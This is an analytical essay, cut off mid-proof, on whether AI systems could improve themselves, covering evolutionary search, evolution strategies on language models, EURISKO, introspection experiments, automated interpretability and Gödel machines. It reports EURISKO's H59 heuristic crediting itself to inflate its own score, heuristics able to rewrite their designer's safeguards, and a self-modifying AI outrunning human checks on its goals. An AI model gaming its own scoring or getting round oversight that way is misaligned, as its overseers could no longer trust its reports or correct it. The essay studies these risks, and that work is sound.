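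### Complex functions in Avida

A search that only preserves working programs will not build anything complicated. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) tested whether mutation and selection could build something complicated in Avida, a computer system in which short programs copy themselves with occasional random errors and compete for processing time.

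The first programs could only copy themselves. The researchers gave extra processing time to any program that performed one of nine logical operations on numbers it received. Harder operations brought larger rewards, from double speed for the simplest to 32 times for the hardest. The hardest, called EQU, compares two numbers digit by digit and marks where they agree. No single mutation could turn the original program into one that performed EQU.

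EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. It evolved in none of another 50 populations in which only EQU earned a reward.

This is the difference between 3,000 trials and 10⁹ in the earlier calculation. The successful populations built EQU from parts that had first evolved for simpler operations. The first program to perform EQU typically differed from its parent by only one or two mutations, but it also relied on many earlier ones. No particular simpler operation was essential, so there were several routes to EQU. Some mutations along the way were harmful when they appeared but proved necessary later, so a search that rejected every harmful mutation would have missed them.

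In Avida, the researchers rewarded simpler functions that could serve as steps toward EQU. Whether an AI would have such intermediate rewards depends on how it scores its attempts. Blind search can advance in stages if a test gives partial credit for a better memory index, even one that the planner can't yet use fully. Giving credit only for solving a hard research problem is like using the Avida environment that rewarded only EQU.

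### How evolution improves its own odds

Blind mutation also works better on some designs than on others, and evolution can produce designs that suit it. In *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) used mutation and selection to evolve simulated electronic circuits. When the task stayed fixed, the circuits usually evolved into tangled designs. They then switched the task every 20 generations between two that shared the same subtasks. For example, one task was to detect whether the inputs differed in both of two pairs, and the other was to detect whether they differed in at least one. Under this switching, the circuits evolved separate modules for the subtasks and adapted to each switch within a few generations.

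Nobody designed those modules or rewarded modularity directly. Circuits with modules survived because a small change could adapt them to the next task. This is some evidence against the commenter's assumption that a system is modular only if somebody designs it that way. It also suggests that an AI that improved itself against one unchanging test might gradually lose the modularity that made it easy to improve.

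The biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart described another advantage in *The Plausibility of Life* (2005). If a mutation lengthens a leg bone, the muscles, nerves and blood vessels adjust without mutations of their own. Muscles grow to fit the bone they attach to, nerves grow out and keep the connections that reach a target, and blood vessels grow towards tissue that lacks oxygen. One blind mutation therefore produces a coordinated change. The change would almost never work if each tissue needed its own matching mutation.

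A neural network in training adjusts in a similar way, as OpenAI Five did after its surgery. An AI could make random changes to a network's architecture and rely on training to adjust the network to them, but each trial would take as long as the training.

### Evolution and the human brain

Natural selection, a blind search, produced human intelligence. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky used this as evidence against the suggestion that each improvement in intelligence might take exponentially more work than the last. He argued that selection had acted on our ancestors with roughly constant strength, and that each improvement in human brains had not taken exponentially more time.

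Yudkowsky set out the argument in more detail in 2013. If returns had diminished steeply, the last stages of human evolution should have taken much longer than the earlier ones. But about 3.2 million years separate the early human relative *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from us. He admitted that named fossils are arbitrary markers, so he relied more on the general record of brain sizes, tools and campfires, in which he saw steady or slightly accelerating progress.

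He also inferred from the growth of the human brain that extra thinking had brought significant benefits. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and a mutation that makes it more efficient lets the body do the same thinking with less brain. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, brains should then have shrunk, but they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

These arguments assume that selection for intelligence didn't greatly intensify. If it did, steady progress could hide rising difficulty. Yudkowsky thought selection probably had intensified, but he answered this objection using the formula for the spread of a mutation. If each new mutation's benefit had become tiny, nearly all new mutations would have disappeared, and evolution would almost have stopped.

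Sexual selection could weaken that answer. A sceptic in Yudkowsky's dialogue *Surprised by Brains* suggests it as the reason brains kept growing. If everyone prefers the cleverest partner, a very small gain in intelligence can bring many more offspring without being much use for solving problems. Yudkowsky accepted in 2013 that his estimate of the returns should be lower to the extent that this happened.

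A commenter in the 2008 thread objected that the evidence comes from a biased sample, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to examine the evidence. Conditions may have happened to favour intelligence for a while in one lineage, and we are looking at that lineage only because we belong to it.

Another commenter replied that such luck should be spread over the whole history of life, not concentrated near the end. Yudkowsky later illustrated the reasoning with lockpickers. Suppose many people each have five hours to open five locks, and every lock takes more than five hours on average. A few will succeed by luck. Among those few, a lock that normally takes a hundred hours will have taken no longer than one that normally takes ten, because anyone who spent longer on it ran out of time. Extremely unlikely steps should therefore appear at roughly equal intervals in the history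 of a planet where they all happened. Life on Earth is billions of years old, so such a step is unlikely to fall within the few million years between *Australopithecus* and us.

That reply makes it unlikely that the final stretch was an enormous fluke. It doesn't fully answer the commenter, who also doubted that evolution steadily produces more intelligent creatures. One lineage that became more intelligent isn't enough to show how often that happens. The record also stops at the human level, so it provides little evidence about how hard further improvements would be.

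### Random changes to trained networks

By the estimate from Fisher's model, a blind search over a billion weights would need about 3.4 billion attempts just to halve its distance from the best ones. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, nevertheless improved language models with up to eight billion weights using only 30 altered copies in each round. Their method, called evolution strategies, repeats four steps:

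1. Make 30 copies of the model and add small random noise to every weight of each copy.
2. Score each copy on the task.
3. Rescale the scores so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.
4. Change the original weights θ to θ + α(Z₁ε₁ + … + Z₃₀ε₃₀)/30, where ε₁ is the noise in the first copy, Z₁ is its rescaled score, and α sets the size of the step.

The weights move towards the noise in good copies and away from the noise in bad ones. The variation is completely blind, but this method combines information from all the copies, including the bad ones, whereas natural selection loses whatever fails to reproduce. The average in the last step is a rough estimate of the direction that gradient descent would calculate.

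The researchers used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player has to reach a target number by doing arithmetic with a few given numbers. They compared their method with PPO and GRPO, two standard training methods that calculate a gradient from the model's successes and failures. Evolution strategies did best on all seven models, including these four:

| Model | Correct before training | Best result with PPO or GRPO | Evolution strategies |
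|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) removed the repeated rounds. Their method, RandOpt, makes up to 5,000 randomly altered copies of a model, tests them all on a small set of examples, keeps the best 50, and answers each new question by a vote among those 50. On tasks in mathematics, programming, chemistry and writing, it mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies when all used the same amount of computing for training.

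The comparison somewhat favors RandOpt because it gets 50 votes on every question, and the other methods also improve when they can vote. With only its best copy, RandOpt did much worse. Gan and Isola also found that many of its gains had little to do with reasoning. In one test of school mathematics, 19.0% of the questions became correct because the model now wrote its answer in the required format, and 12.3% because it reached a right answer it had previously missed.

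Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and tested whether they required changing the weights. A language model scores every possible next word. The researchers left the weights unchanged and added a fixed set of random numbers to those scores, with a different set for each voter. On a set of mathematics problems, the unmodified model got 63.3% right, a vote among copies with altered weights got 74.7%, and a vote among copies with altered scores got 81.3%. Asking the unmodified model each problem many times, with some randomness in its answers, and taking the most common answer gave 77.7%.

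Dufour and colleagues concluded that the gains come from producing varied answers, selecting the copies of the network that give better ones, and voting. Better networks may exist close to the original, but the gains don't require them. Their other results support this. On Countdown, averaging the selected copies into one network raised the score only from 66.6% to 68.4%, while taking a vote among them raised it to about 91%.

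This criticism is strong against RandOpt but doesn't directly apply to evolution strategies, which produce one changed network and need no vote. The work by Qiu and colleagues is therefore the best evidence that blind changes can improve a network's weights, but their main test used a single kind of puzzle.

### Why training changes the odds

Neither method would work on an untrained network. When Gan and Isola tried RandOpt on networks with random weights, the scores stayed near zero at every size. RandOpt also failed on a very small trained model and began to help substantially at around 1.5 billion weights. The share of random changes that improved a model's score by at least a given amount rose steadily with the size of the model.

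The same effect appears in a much simpler network that predicts how a curve will continue. Researchers tried 1,000 random changes to its weights to see whether any would make it continue a straight line. When the network was untrained, the changes barely affected its predictions, and none came close. When it had been trained on many kinds of curve, different changes produced different plausible continuations, and the best one matched the line well. When it had been trained only on straight lines, it was already almost perfect, so the changes had nothing to improve. Random changes helped when training had given the network a variety of abilities without settling which it would use.

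Fisher's model helps explain this, because n counts only the dimensions that affect fitness. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) describes evidence that useful changes to a trained model lie in far fewer dimensions than the model has weights. In an extreme case that Gan and Isola cite, other researchers improved a model's mathematical reasoning by adjusting only 13 numbers. If 100 combinations of weights matter for a task and small changes to the rest do no harm, a random change to a billion weights has roughly the same chance of helping as Fisher's model gives for n = 100.

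Training by gradient descent supplies both conditions. It has already found the weights that make the model fluent in language and arithmetic, so only a comparatively small adjustment remains. Nothing in these experiments suggests that blind search could have found those weights.

An AI could still use the method to improve itself. The altered copies don't have to communicate, so an AI with enough computers could test thousands of them at once. In one search, Gan and Isola tested 2,000 copies in 3.2 minutes on 200 processors. The result was less impressive than the speed, since the search reached 70% on Countdown with a model that scored about 67% unmodified in later tests by Dufour and colleagues. The method also needs tasks whose answers are easy to check and count.

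More guesses don't seem to help indefinitely. The gains in Gan and Isola's experiments levelled off as the number of copies and the size of the models increased. They suggested that further progress might require searching farther from the trained weights, where good solutions could again be too rare to find without guidance.

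## What insight into one's own algorithms means

Before an AI can look for a better memory algorithm, it has to know what "better" means. Hal Finney raised this in the 2008 thread. A new algorithm might store memories better but retrieve them worse, he wrote, or give better answers but take longer. Finney, a professional programmer, didn't expect that he could significantly improve many standard algorithms. He also asked whether the example involved any real gain in intelligence, since an optimising compiler can speed up database access without becoming any smarter.

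Yudkowsky answered that a reasonably sophisticated AI would have something like an internal economy, with a single currency for the value of each part's work. To give its memory system any computer time, for example, the AI must have beliefs about why remembering things is good and which other tasks it helps with. The AI would know what its code does and why, so it wouldn't be trying to improve inscrutable code with no known purpose.

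An example with invented numbers shows how this would settle Finney's question. Suppose X takes 0.1 seconds per retrieval and misses a relevant memory 5% of the time, while X+1 takes 0.3 seconds and misses one 2% of the time. If the planner loses ten seconds whenever a memory is missing, the average time per retrieval, including the planner's lost time, is 0.6 seconds with X and 0.5 with X+1, so the AI should switch. If the planner loses only five seconds, the averages are 0.35 and 0.4, and the AI should keep X.

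An AI that knows what a missed memory costs can therefore score any proposed X+1. It still has to think of one.

### Four kinds of insight

People in the thread used "insight" and "understanding" for at least four different things:

- Access: the AI can read its own code.
- Purpose: it knows what each part is for and which other parts need it.
- Prediction: it can tell what a change will probably do before trying it.
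- Proof: it can show by logical argument that a change must have a certain effect.

An AI can have some of these without the others. Anyone can download the weights of an open language model without learning what most of them do. Long before anyone knew about genes, horse breeders could predict that two fast horses would probably have a fast foal. When the OpenAI researchers widened a layer of OpenAI Five, they could prove that the network would behave as before, although they didn't know what its existing weights did.

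Yudkowsky's answer to Finney was about purpose. In reply to the main objection, he said that an AI would choose its changes by "deterministic abstract reasoning", which requires at least prediction and perhaps proof. The Gödel machine, a proposed self-rewriting program, must prove that a change will help before making it. Most human programmers work with only the first three, and their predictions are often wrong.

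### How many trials insight saves

A simple, illustrative measure of prediction is the chance q that a proposed change helps. If the AI keeps proposing changes and each has the same independent chance, it needs 1/q trials on average to find one that helps. It is convenient to count the saving from insight in bits, where each bit halves the number of trials:

bits saved = log₂(new q / old q)

Suppose one random change in a million helps, and insight raises this to one in ten. The average number of trials needed to find a helpful change then falls from a million to ten, a reduction by a factor of 100,000, or about 17 bits.

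Thinking also takes time, but it can easily save more than it takes. If a trial takes a minute and the AI spends an hour thinking before each one, it will find an improvement in about ten hours. Trying random changes at one a minute would take almost two years.

Dendral, a chemistry program begun in the 1960s, shows this kind of saving in practice. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, describe how it worked out the structure of a molecule from its formula and some laboratory measurements. In one problem, each added source of knowledge left fewer structures to consider:

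| Knowledge added | Structures left | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 | |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 | 1.5 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 | 3.5 |
| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 | 0.3 |
| Rules for interpreting magnetic resonance data | 1 | 20.0 |

Some of the last saving came from the magnetic resonance data themselves rather than from the rules for interpreting them, but the program could not have used the data without those rules.

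The measure also suggests that perfect insight is worth little more than good insight. Going from one success in ten to certainty saves another 3.3 bits, or nine trials. Nine trials matter much only if each is very slow or dangerous. If every trial meant two months of training, as it did for the retrained version of OpenAI Five, ten in a row would take 20 months. And an AI may not get a second trial if the first produces a successor with different goals that takes control and won't give it up.

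### Looking several steps ahead

On this measure, blind mutation and complete insight are opposite ends of a scale. Yudkowsky thought they also differed in kind. One commenter had argued that intelligence already guided evolution, because animals use their brains to choose mates. Yudkowsky replied with a caricature in which Jane Cavewoman falls in love with Johnny Caveman because she foresees that a slight, useless mutation in his visual cortex will open the way for useful ones later. Real mate choice involves no such foresight, so he thought natural selection was still blind.

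An AI that understood its own design could do what Jane does in the caricature. It could make a first change that was useless by itself because it had already planned the second and third.

The measure can include this advantage if q is the chance of getting the whole combination right. In the earlier example, blind search needed about a billion trials to find three changes that each had a 0.001 chance of being right and only worked together. If insight raises each chance to 0.1, the search takes about a thousand trials. That insight would save 6.6 bits on a single change, 20 bits on three and 66 bits on ten. Measuring insight on single changes therefore badly understates its value for long plans.

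Yudkowsky saw the same pattern in chess. Another commenter had noticed that people seem to gain chess skill roughly in proportion to their practice, while chess programs needed exponentially faster computers. Yudkowsky explained that people learn regularities in the game, while the programs searched through moves. Lenat and Feigenbaum made a similar point about AI in general. Faster hardware divides the search time by a constant, but knowledge may make that time grow more slowly as problems get larger. With 30 possible moves at each turn, there are about 590 trillion ways to play the next ten turns. A player who can narrow each choice to three plausible moves has only 59,049 to consider.

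Chess programs overtook people without such insight. Yudkowsky acknowledged this and attributed it to human engineers, who kept making computers exponentially faster. A large enough advantage in speed can make up for a lack of insight, at least in a game with clear rules and a quick test of who won.

### Why reading the code is not enough

Ben Jones claimed that an AI with "full visibility and understanding" of its own workings would have no need for trial and error. Full visibility alone isn't enough. For example, a program can start with any positive whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat this until it reaches 1. A child could follow every line, but the program's behaviour is irregular. Starting from 27, it climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. The mathematician Lothar Collatz posed the problem in 1937, and for more than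 eighty years afterwards nobody could prove whether the program stops for every starting number.

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that the difficulty is general. Rice's theorem applies to any property of what a program does, rather than how its text is written, that some programs have and others don't. It states that no procedure can examine an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it has the property.

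The memory example shows why. Suppose an AI had a perfect checker for the property "returns every memory that matches the cue". For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then acts as a memory system known to have the property. The new program has the property if P eventually stops, but not if P runs forever, because then it never returns anything. We could therefore use the checker to find out whether any program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

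As with live updates, this rules out only a method that works on every program. Programmers can easily prove that a five-line function adds two numbers. An AI could likewise write X+1 in a style that makes proofs easy and discard any version it couldn't analyse.

Jones might answer that an AI that has only read its code doesn't yet understand it. That is fair, but if understanding means knowing the effect of every possible change, his claim is true by definition and doesn't explain how an AI would acquire that understanding. One of the usual ways is to run the program and see what happens.

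Some of the facts an AI needs aren't in its code. For example, whether X+1 is better than X depends partly on what the AI will have to remember next month. The AI can form good expectations about that, but it can't become certain by studying itself.

### EURISKO's rules about rules

EURISKO, an early program, had access to much of its own code and some knowledge of what the code was for. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat conceived it in 1976 and developed it at Stanford over the following years. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, describes how the program learned by discovery, using heuristics, or rules of thumb about what is worth trying.

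EURISKO stored each concept as a "unit", a record with named entries called slots. A unit's slots might hold examples of the concept, more general concepts, and a score for the concept's worth. Heuristics were units too, so a heuristic that could modify a concept could also modify another heuristic, or itself.

Lenat gives an example involving a heuristic called H12:

1. H12 had worked many times. Another heuristic recommended generalising anything that had often succeeded, so EURISKO added that task to its list.
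2. A third heuristic noticed that H12 first checked whether it might be relevant to a task, using conditions joined by AND. It changed AND to OR, which produced a new rule, H12′.
3. H12′ passed this first check much more often than H12 did, but it turned out to be truly relevant no more often.
4. EURISKO deleted H12′ and wrote several new heuristics that would each have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. Another prohibited any generalisation of that first check.
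5. It expected most of these to be wrong or too extreme, so it followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually kept the first and a variant of the second.

EURISKO used the failure of H12′ to make better proposals later, which raised its q, whereas a purely blind search would have discarded H12′ and learned nothing from it.

This kind of learning was slow because testing a new heuristic took about ten times as much work as testing an ordinary concept. EURISKO might have to use the heuristic to create a dozen concepts and then test those. Lenat hoped the program would also improve the code that controlled what it did next, and he stored that code where EURISKO could edit it. He reported that its edits there "always resulted in bugs", which he attributed partly to its poor grasp of programming.

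EURISKO's access to its own scoring system also caused a problem. A heuristic called H59 quickly reached a worth of 999, nearly the maximum. Lenat eventually found that whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics could also change any safeguard he wrote, so he finally made a small part of the program impossible for them to modify. Another heuristic said that all machine-written heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. By chance, it was one of the first that EURISKO deleted.

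### Why changes to raw code failed

Lenat's previous program, AM, had explored elementary mathematics by changing short pieces of Lisp code. For example, AM defined a set of sets as a set whose elements are all sets. Replacing "set" with "list" in this definition gives a list of lists, which is also a reasonable concept. Changes like this produced useful concepts so often that Lenat assumed the same method would work on heuristics.

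A heuristic consisted of an IF part and a THEN part, each of which could be more than a page of Lisp, and changing something in the middle nearly always produced a useless or harmful rule. Lenat came to think that AM had succeeded largely by luck, because it had been exploring short Lisp programs, and Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that such programs often express interesting mathematical ideas. AM did worse once its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page.

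He solved this by dividing the IF and THEN parts into many smaller slots. For example, many heuristics printed something as their last step, so he created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the printing instructions there. The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to three. The same simple changes that had failed before, such as combining two pieces or replacing one term with another, now often produced good heuristics.

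A change can break less in a shorter piece of code. But Lenat emphasised that the name of a slot also indicated what its code was for, what form it should take and roughly how long it should run. He wrote that this knowledge made meaningful changes possible "almost all the time, rather than almost never". EURISKO had access to its heuristics before and after the division, but afterwards it also had information about the purpose of each small piece.

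Lenat gives no count of successes before and after, and he changed other things over the same six years, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. Still, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown gave representation a "crucial and unique role" in such discoveries. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) also credits Lenat with showing that a discovery program needs a close match between the form of its representations and their meaning.

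People did much of the dividing, but EURISKO later did some too, adding about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. While it was designing computer chips, its list of a device's parts grew too long, so it replaced the list with separate slots for gates, wires and other components, which made later designs easier to modify. This is probably the clearest case of EURISKO improving its own means of improvement.

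The program was less successful with ordinary Lisp code. It identified the test EQ as a faster, stricter version of EQUAL and began substituting EQ for EQUAL in its own code. Most of these substitutions introduced bugs, though a few were improvements. Lenat compared large programs to objects in unstable equilibrium, where a random change is likely to cause an error. Schulte and colleagues later found that over a third of random edits to working software were harmless, but such edits were of little use to EURISKO, which needed changes that gave it something new.

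One experiment with EQ also counts against Jones. EURISKO tried adding an EQ test in front of EQUAL, and to Lenat's surprise EQUAL became faster. The result exposed a flaw in that version of Lisp that made EQUAL unnecessarily slow when comparing an object with itself. Lenat knew what both functions were for but still predicted the wrong result, and a trial corrected him.

### What the heuristics contributed

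EURISKO's best-known success came in a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Each ship had about 50 design choices, so EURISKO could not try every possible fleet. At first it changed its designs at random and ran simulated battles between them. It gradually found patterns, for example that smaller ships and more armour worked better, and turned them into heuristics that limited further changes. Most players brought about 20 large ships to the 1981 national tournament. EURISKO's fleet had 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons, and it won. The organisers then changed the rules, and a new EURISKO fleet won again in 1982.

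Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for this and EURISKO 40%. He checked the program's work about every twelve hours of running time, removed heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he understood and liked.

A more direct comparison came from a simulation of animal evolution. The animals hardly improved when mutations were random, but improved quickly when heuristics guided the mutations. For example, EURISKO had detected that successful changes in one trait often came with a particular change in another, so it began making both changes together. One animal acquired thicker, whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears in a single generation.

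EURISKO could do this without knowing why an animal with smaller ears would do better in the cold. It could make predictions with little knowledge of purpose, and that was enough to make its search far from blind. But a heuristic drawn from past successes is most reliable for changes like those already tried, and less reliable for plans whose first steps bring no benefit.

### Why EURISKO stopped improving

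EURISKO did not achieve runaway self-improvement. In elementary mathematics, it considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and found 200 interesting. These included 11 valuable heuristics, but none was a powerful new heuristic for that field. In chip design, only about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting, so even with the heuristics, about nine bits of search remained.

By 1987 EURISKO had run for several thousand hours. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that it was limited by how little it had known at the start, rather than by computing time, as they had expected, or by the need to learn new representations, as they had hoped. They compared the program to a campfire that dies because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees. In *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989), Lenat explained that most learning happens at the edge of what the learner already knows, so a program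 that knows little learns slowly.

Lenat had by then begun Cyc, a project to enter the common knowledge of adults into a computer by hand. He expected that by about the end of 1994 Cyc would know enough to learn mostly by itself, but his team was still entering knowledge by hand long after that.

Nobody tested this explanation by giving EURISKO much more knowledge and running it again. The explanation also suited the project Lenat was working on at the time. His earlier account, which emphasised representation, had a similar weakness. He admitted in 1983 that it was circular, because he had drawn his criteria for success from the same experiments he used them to explain.

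If either explanation is right, it matters for AI systems built on language models. These models are trained on much of what people have written, so they have far more general knowledge than EURISKO did. But most of that knowledge is stored in their weights, which are even harder to change piece by piece than EURISKO's page-long rules.

### What language models can detect in themselves

An agent built on a language model can read its scaffold as easily as any other code, and some agents rewrite theirs. Its weights are as opaque to it as they are to people. But people can often report what they are thinking about without examining their neurons, and researchers have tested whether language models can do something similar.

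In these experiments, researchers find a pattern in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to a concept, such as bread. They add this pattern while the model is working and ask whether it notices an injected thought. They ask the same question in runs where they haven't added anything.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports several rates. The detection rate is how often the model reports something unusual after a concept is injected, and the false positive rate is how often it does so without an injection. A model that always claimed to notice something would score 100% on both, so the detection rate is meaningful only if it exceeds the false positive rate. The introspection rate is how often the model both detects an injection and names the right concept.

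Naming the concept is weak evidence on its own. If someone adds the pattern for bread shortly before the model answers, it may well output "bread" without having noticed anything about its own state.

Of the 500 concepts in that study, the model detected 242 at least 32% of the time and the other 258 less often. A statistical model that used only the injected patterns explained 44.4% of the variation in detection rates. How often the model detects an injection therefore depends a good deal on which concept the researchers inject.

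False alarm rates varied with the model's training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several versions of Anthropic's model Claude. The versions released as products almost never reported an injection when there wasn't one. Base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants, raised false alarms fairly often. None of them named injected concepts correctly more often than it raised false alarms.

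Some models have a limited and unreliable ability to detect changes in their own state, but this falls far short of insight into their algorithms. A model that correctly reports an injected thought about bread has some information about what its network is doing at that moment, but not about how the network searches its memory or what would happen if someone changed a particular layer. Detecting the thought therefore doesn't make the model any better prepared to modify its own network.

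### Letting an AI interpret its own network

An AI might get further by studying its network from the outside, as human researchers do. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithms a network has learned. A forum post from 2023, *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, argues that automating this research could allow an AI to improve itself very quickly. The argument has four steps:

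1. An AI becomes good enough at interpretability to work out the algorithms in its own weights.
2. It writes some of them out as ordinary code and replaces those parts of the network with the code.
3. It can reason about this code much more easily than about weights, so it can find improvements.
4. It installs the improvements directly, without a long and expensive training run.

If all this worked, it would supply the insight that Yudkowsky assumed in 2008. It would also remove the retraining delay, currently one of the better reasons to expect slow progress. The post describes this as dangerous, because an AI could change faster than anyone could check its goals. It recommends that laboratories keep intelligent machines out of interpretability research and not let an AI examine its own weights.

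One commenter replied that interpretability might make AI safer, since people could use it to detect undesirable goals as they formed. The author welcomed tools for detecting deceit but doubted that a network would contain an explicit statement of its goals. Another commenter pointed out that people who work on AI safety usually use "interpretability" to mean interpretation by separate tools, not an AI studying itself, but thought developers would probably give an AI such tools anyway if the tools made it more capable.

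The post lists its assumptions, including that the translation is possible and that the resulting code is easier to reason about than the weights. The author was least sure that the code would run efficiently enough, because today's chips are extremely good at the matrix multiplication that networks use.

The assumption that the code would be easier to reason about may be just as doubtful. Lenat and Feigenbaum believed that nearly all of an intelligent system's power comes from how much it knows. If that is true of language models, a faithful translation might contain a few compact algorithms and a huge number of facts and special cases. The AI could improve the algorithms, but the rest could be as hard to work with as the weights. EURISKO's rules were in readable Lisp from the start, but that helped little until they were in small pieces with known purposes.

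A partial translation could still be useful, and the post allows for parts of the network to remain as they are. An AI that understood only how it retrieves memories could make better guesses about what to change in that process. To replace that part of the network with new code, though, it would need to know that the code did the same job. It could compare the two on many examples, though they might still differ on untested ones, or it could look for a proof that they are equivalent.

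## Self-modification justified by proof

If an AI could prove that a new part would work better than the old one, it wouldn't have to try the part out first. This is the strongest reading of the "deterministic abstract reasoning" in Yudkowsky's reply. By 2008 there was a detailed design for a program that changes itself only when it has such a proof.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal statement can refer to itself.

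The initial program has two parts that run side by side. One is an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world and doesn't have to be very good. The other is a proof searcher. It reasons from axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. There are six kinds:

- how each instruction changes the state of the hardware;
- what each event and action is worth, including the cost of computing;
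- what the designers know about how the environment responds;
- the ordinary rules of arithmetic, probability and handling text;
- the machine's initial state, including the full text of its own program;
- the utility function, which defines what the machine should maximise, such as its expected total reward over the rest of its life.

A program can contain a complete description of itself, despite the apparent circularity, because it can include instructions for printing its own text.

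The proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. The programs can add a line only by quoting an axiom, by applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or by recording something the machine observes in its own memory, so they can't write an invalid proof. Schmidhuber allowed observations partly because the fastest way to find out what a program outputs is sometimes to run it.

The searcher gives shorter programs more time. In the simplest version, each extra binary digit in a program halves its share of the time. If a 30-digit program would find the proof in 1,000 steps, the searcher might take about two trillion steps to find it, or 37 minutes at a billion steps a second. With a 100-digit program, it could take about 80 million billion years. Schmidhuber expected the machine to speed up its own searcher, but it would first have to find a proof that justified doing so.

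One of these small programs can also propose a complete replacement for the machine's software. The machine installs it only after proving a statement of this form:

u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t)

Here u is the expected utility, given the state of the machine and its environment at time t. Because checking a proof takes time, the statement concerns a moment slightly in the future. If the machine finishes checking by that moment, it switches to the new program, which can overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

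A machine that doesn't switch keeps searching and may find something better. Suppose that installing X+1 now is worth 10 units, while waiting is worth 12 because a much better algorithm will probably turn up soon. The inequality is then false, so the machine waits. Schmidhuber therefore called every rewrite the machine makes "globally optimal", meaning only that the rewrite is better than waiting according to the machine's own utility function and axioms. The result also assumes that the axioms don't contradict one another.

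Some proofs might be easy. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. The machine could prove that the change is worth the short time it takes to make, without calculating the exact value of making it or not. He accepted that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, but argued that people can't do much in such cases either.

People, however, can often make a useful change without first proving that it will help. OpenAI researchers widened a layer of OpenAI Five without proof that the extra neurons would help, and found out whether they did by training the network. Schmidhuber also described a relaxed machine that replaces > with ≥, so that it accepts any change it can prove harmless. It could make changes like the widening if the extra computation did no harm, but the proof wouldn't help it choose among thousands of harmless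 changes.

### Yudkowsky's doubts

When a commenter brought up the Gödel machine in the 2008 thread, Yudkowsky agreed that it involved the kind of recursion he had described. But he thought the problem was "somewhat more difficult than Schmidhuber seems to think it is, to put it mildly". He also suspected that some of Schmidhuber's suggestions would hamper the machine by protecting one of its levels from change. He didn't explain either doubt, because the explanation belonged to a series of posts he didn't expect to write.

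The doubt about a protected level doesn't fit the published design very well. Schmidhuber emphasised that the machine can modify all of its software, and the only things it can't rewrite are a few that belong to the hardware, such as the clock. The doubt about difficulty was better founded. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described one source of the difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it can approve a successor built on the same principles, which can approve another, and so on.

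### Trusting a successor without predicting it

An AI can't approve a more intelligent successor by checking each of its future actions in advance. If it could predict them all, the successor wouldn't be more intelligent. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in a paper announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.)

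The online article *Vingean reflection* illustrates the principle with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, which gave them good reason to believe it would try to win. An AI likewise needs to establish something general about its successor, such as "every action it takes will be safe".

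Suppose the AI and its successor both act only after proving that the action is safe. The AI can read the successor's code and confirm that it follows this rule. But that shows only that the successor will have a proof of safety for each action. To conclude that the actions will be safe, the AI must also accept that whatever the successor proves is true. If the two use the same axioms and rules, the AI has to accept this about its own proofs as well.

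The AI already believes each thing it proves, but it would also have to trust all its possible proofs in advance, including those it hasn't seen. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that prevents this.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □φ for the statement "T can prove φ". Löb's theorem is that if T can prove □φ → φ ("if T can prove φ, then φ is true"), then T can prove φ.

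The proof uses a statement L that refers to its own provability. Gödel's methods make it possible to construct L so that T can prove it equivalent to □L → φ. The argument then has six steps:

1. Since L implies □L → φ, T can prove □L → □(□L → φ).
2. If T can prove both an implication and its first half, it can prove the second half. T can verify this about itself, so it can prove □L → (□□L → □φ).
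3. T can also verify that whatever it proves, it can prove that it proves. This gives □L → □□L, and combining it with step 2 gives □L → □φ.
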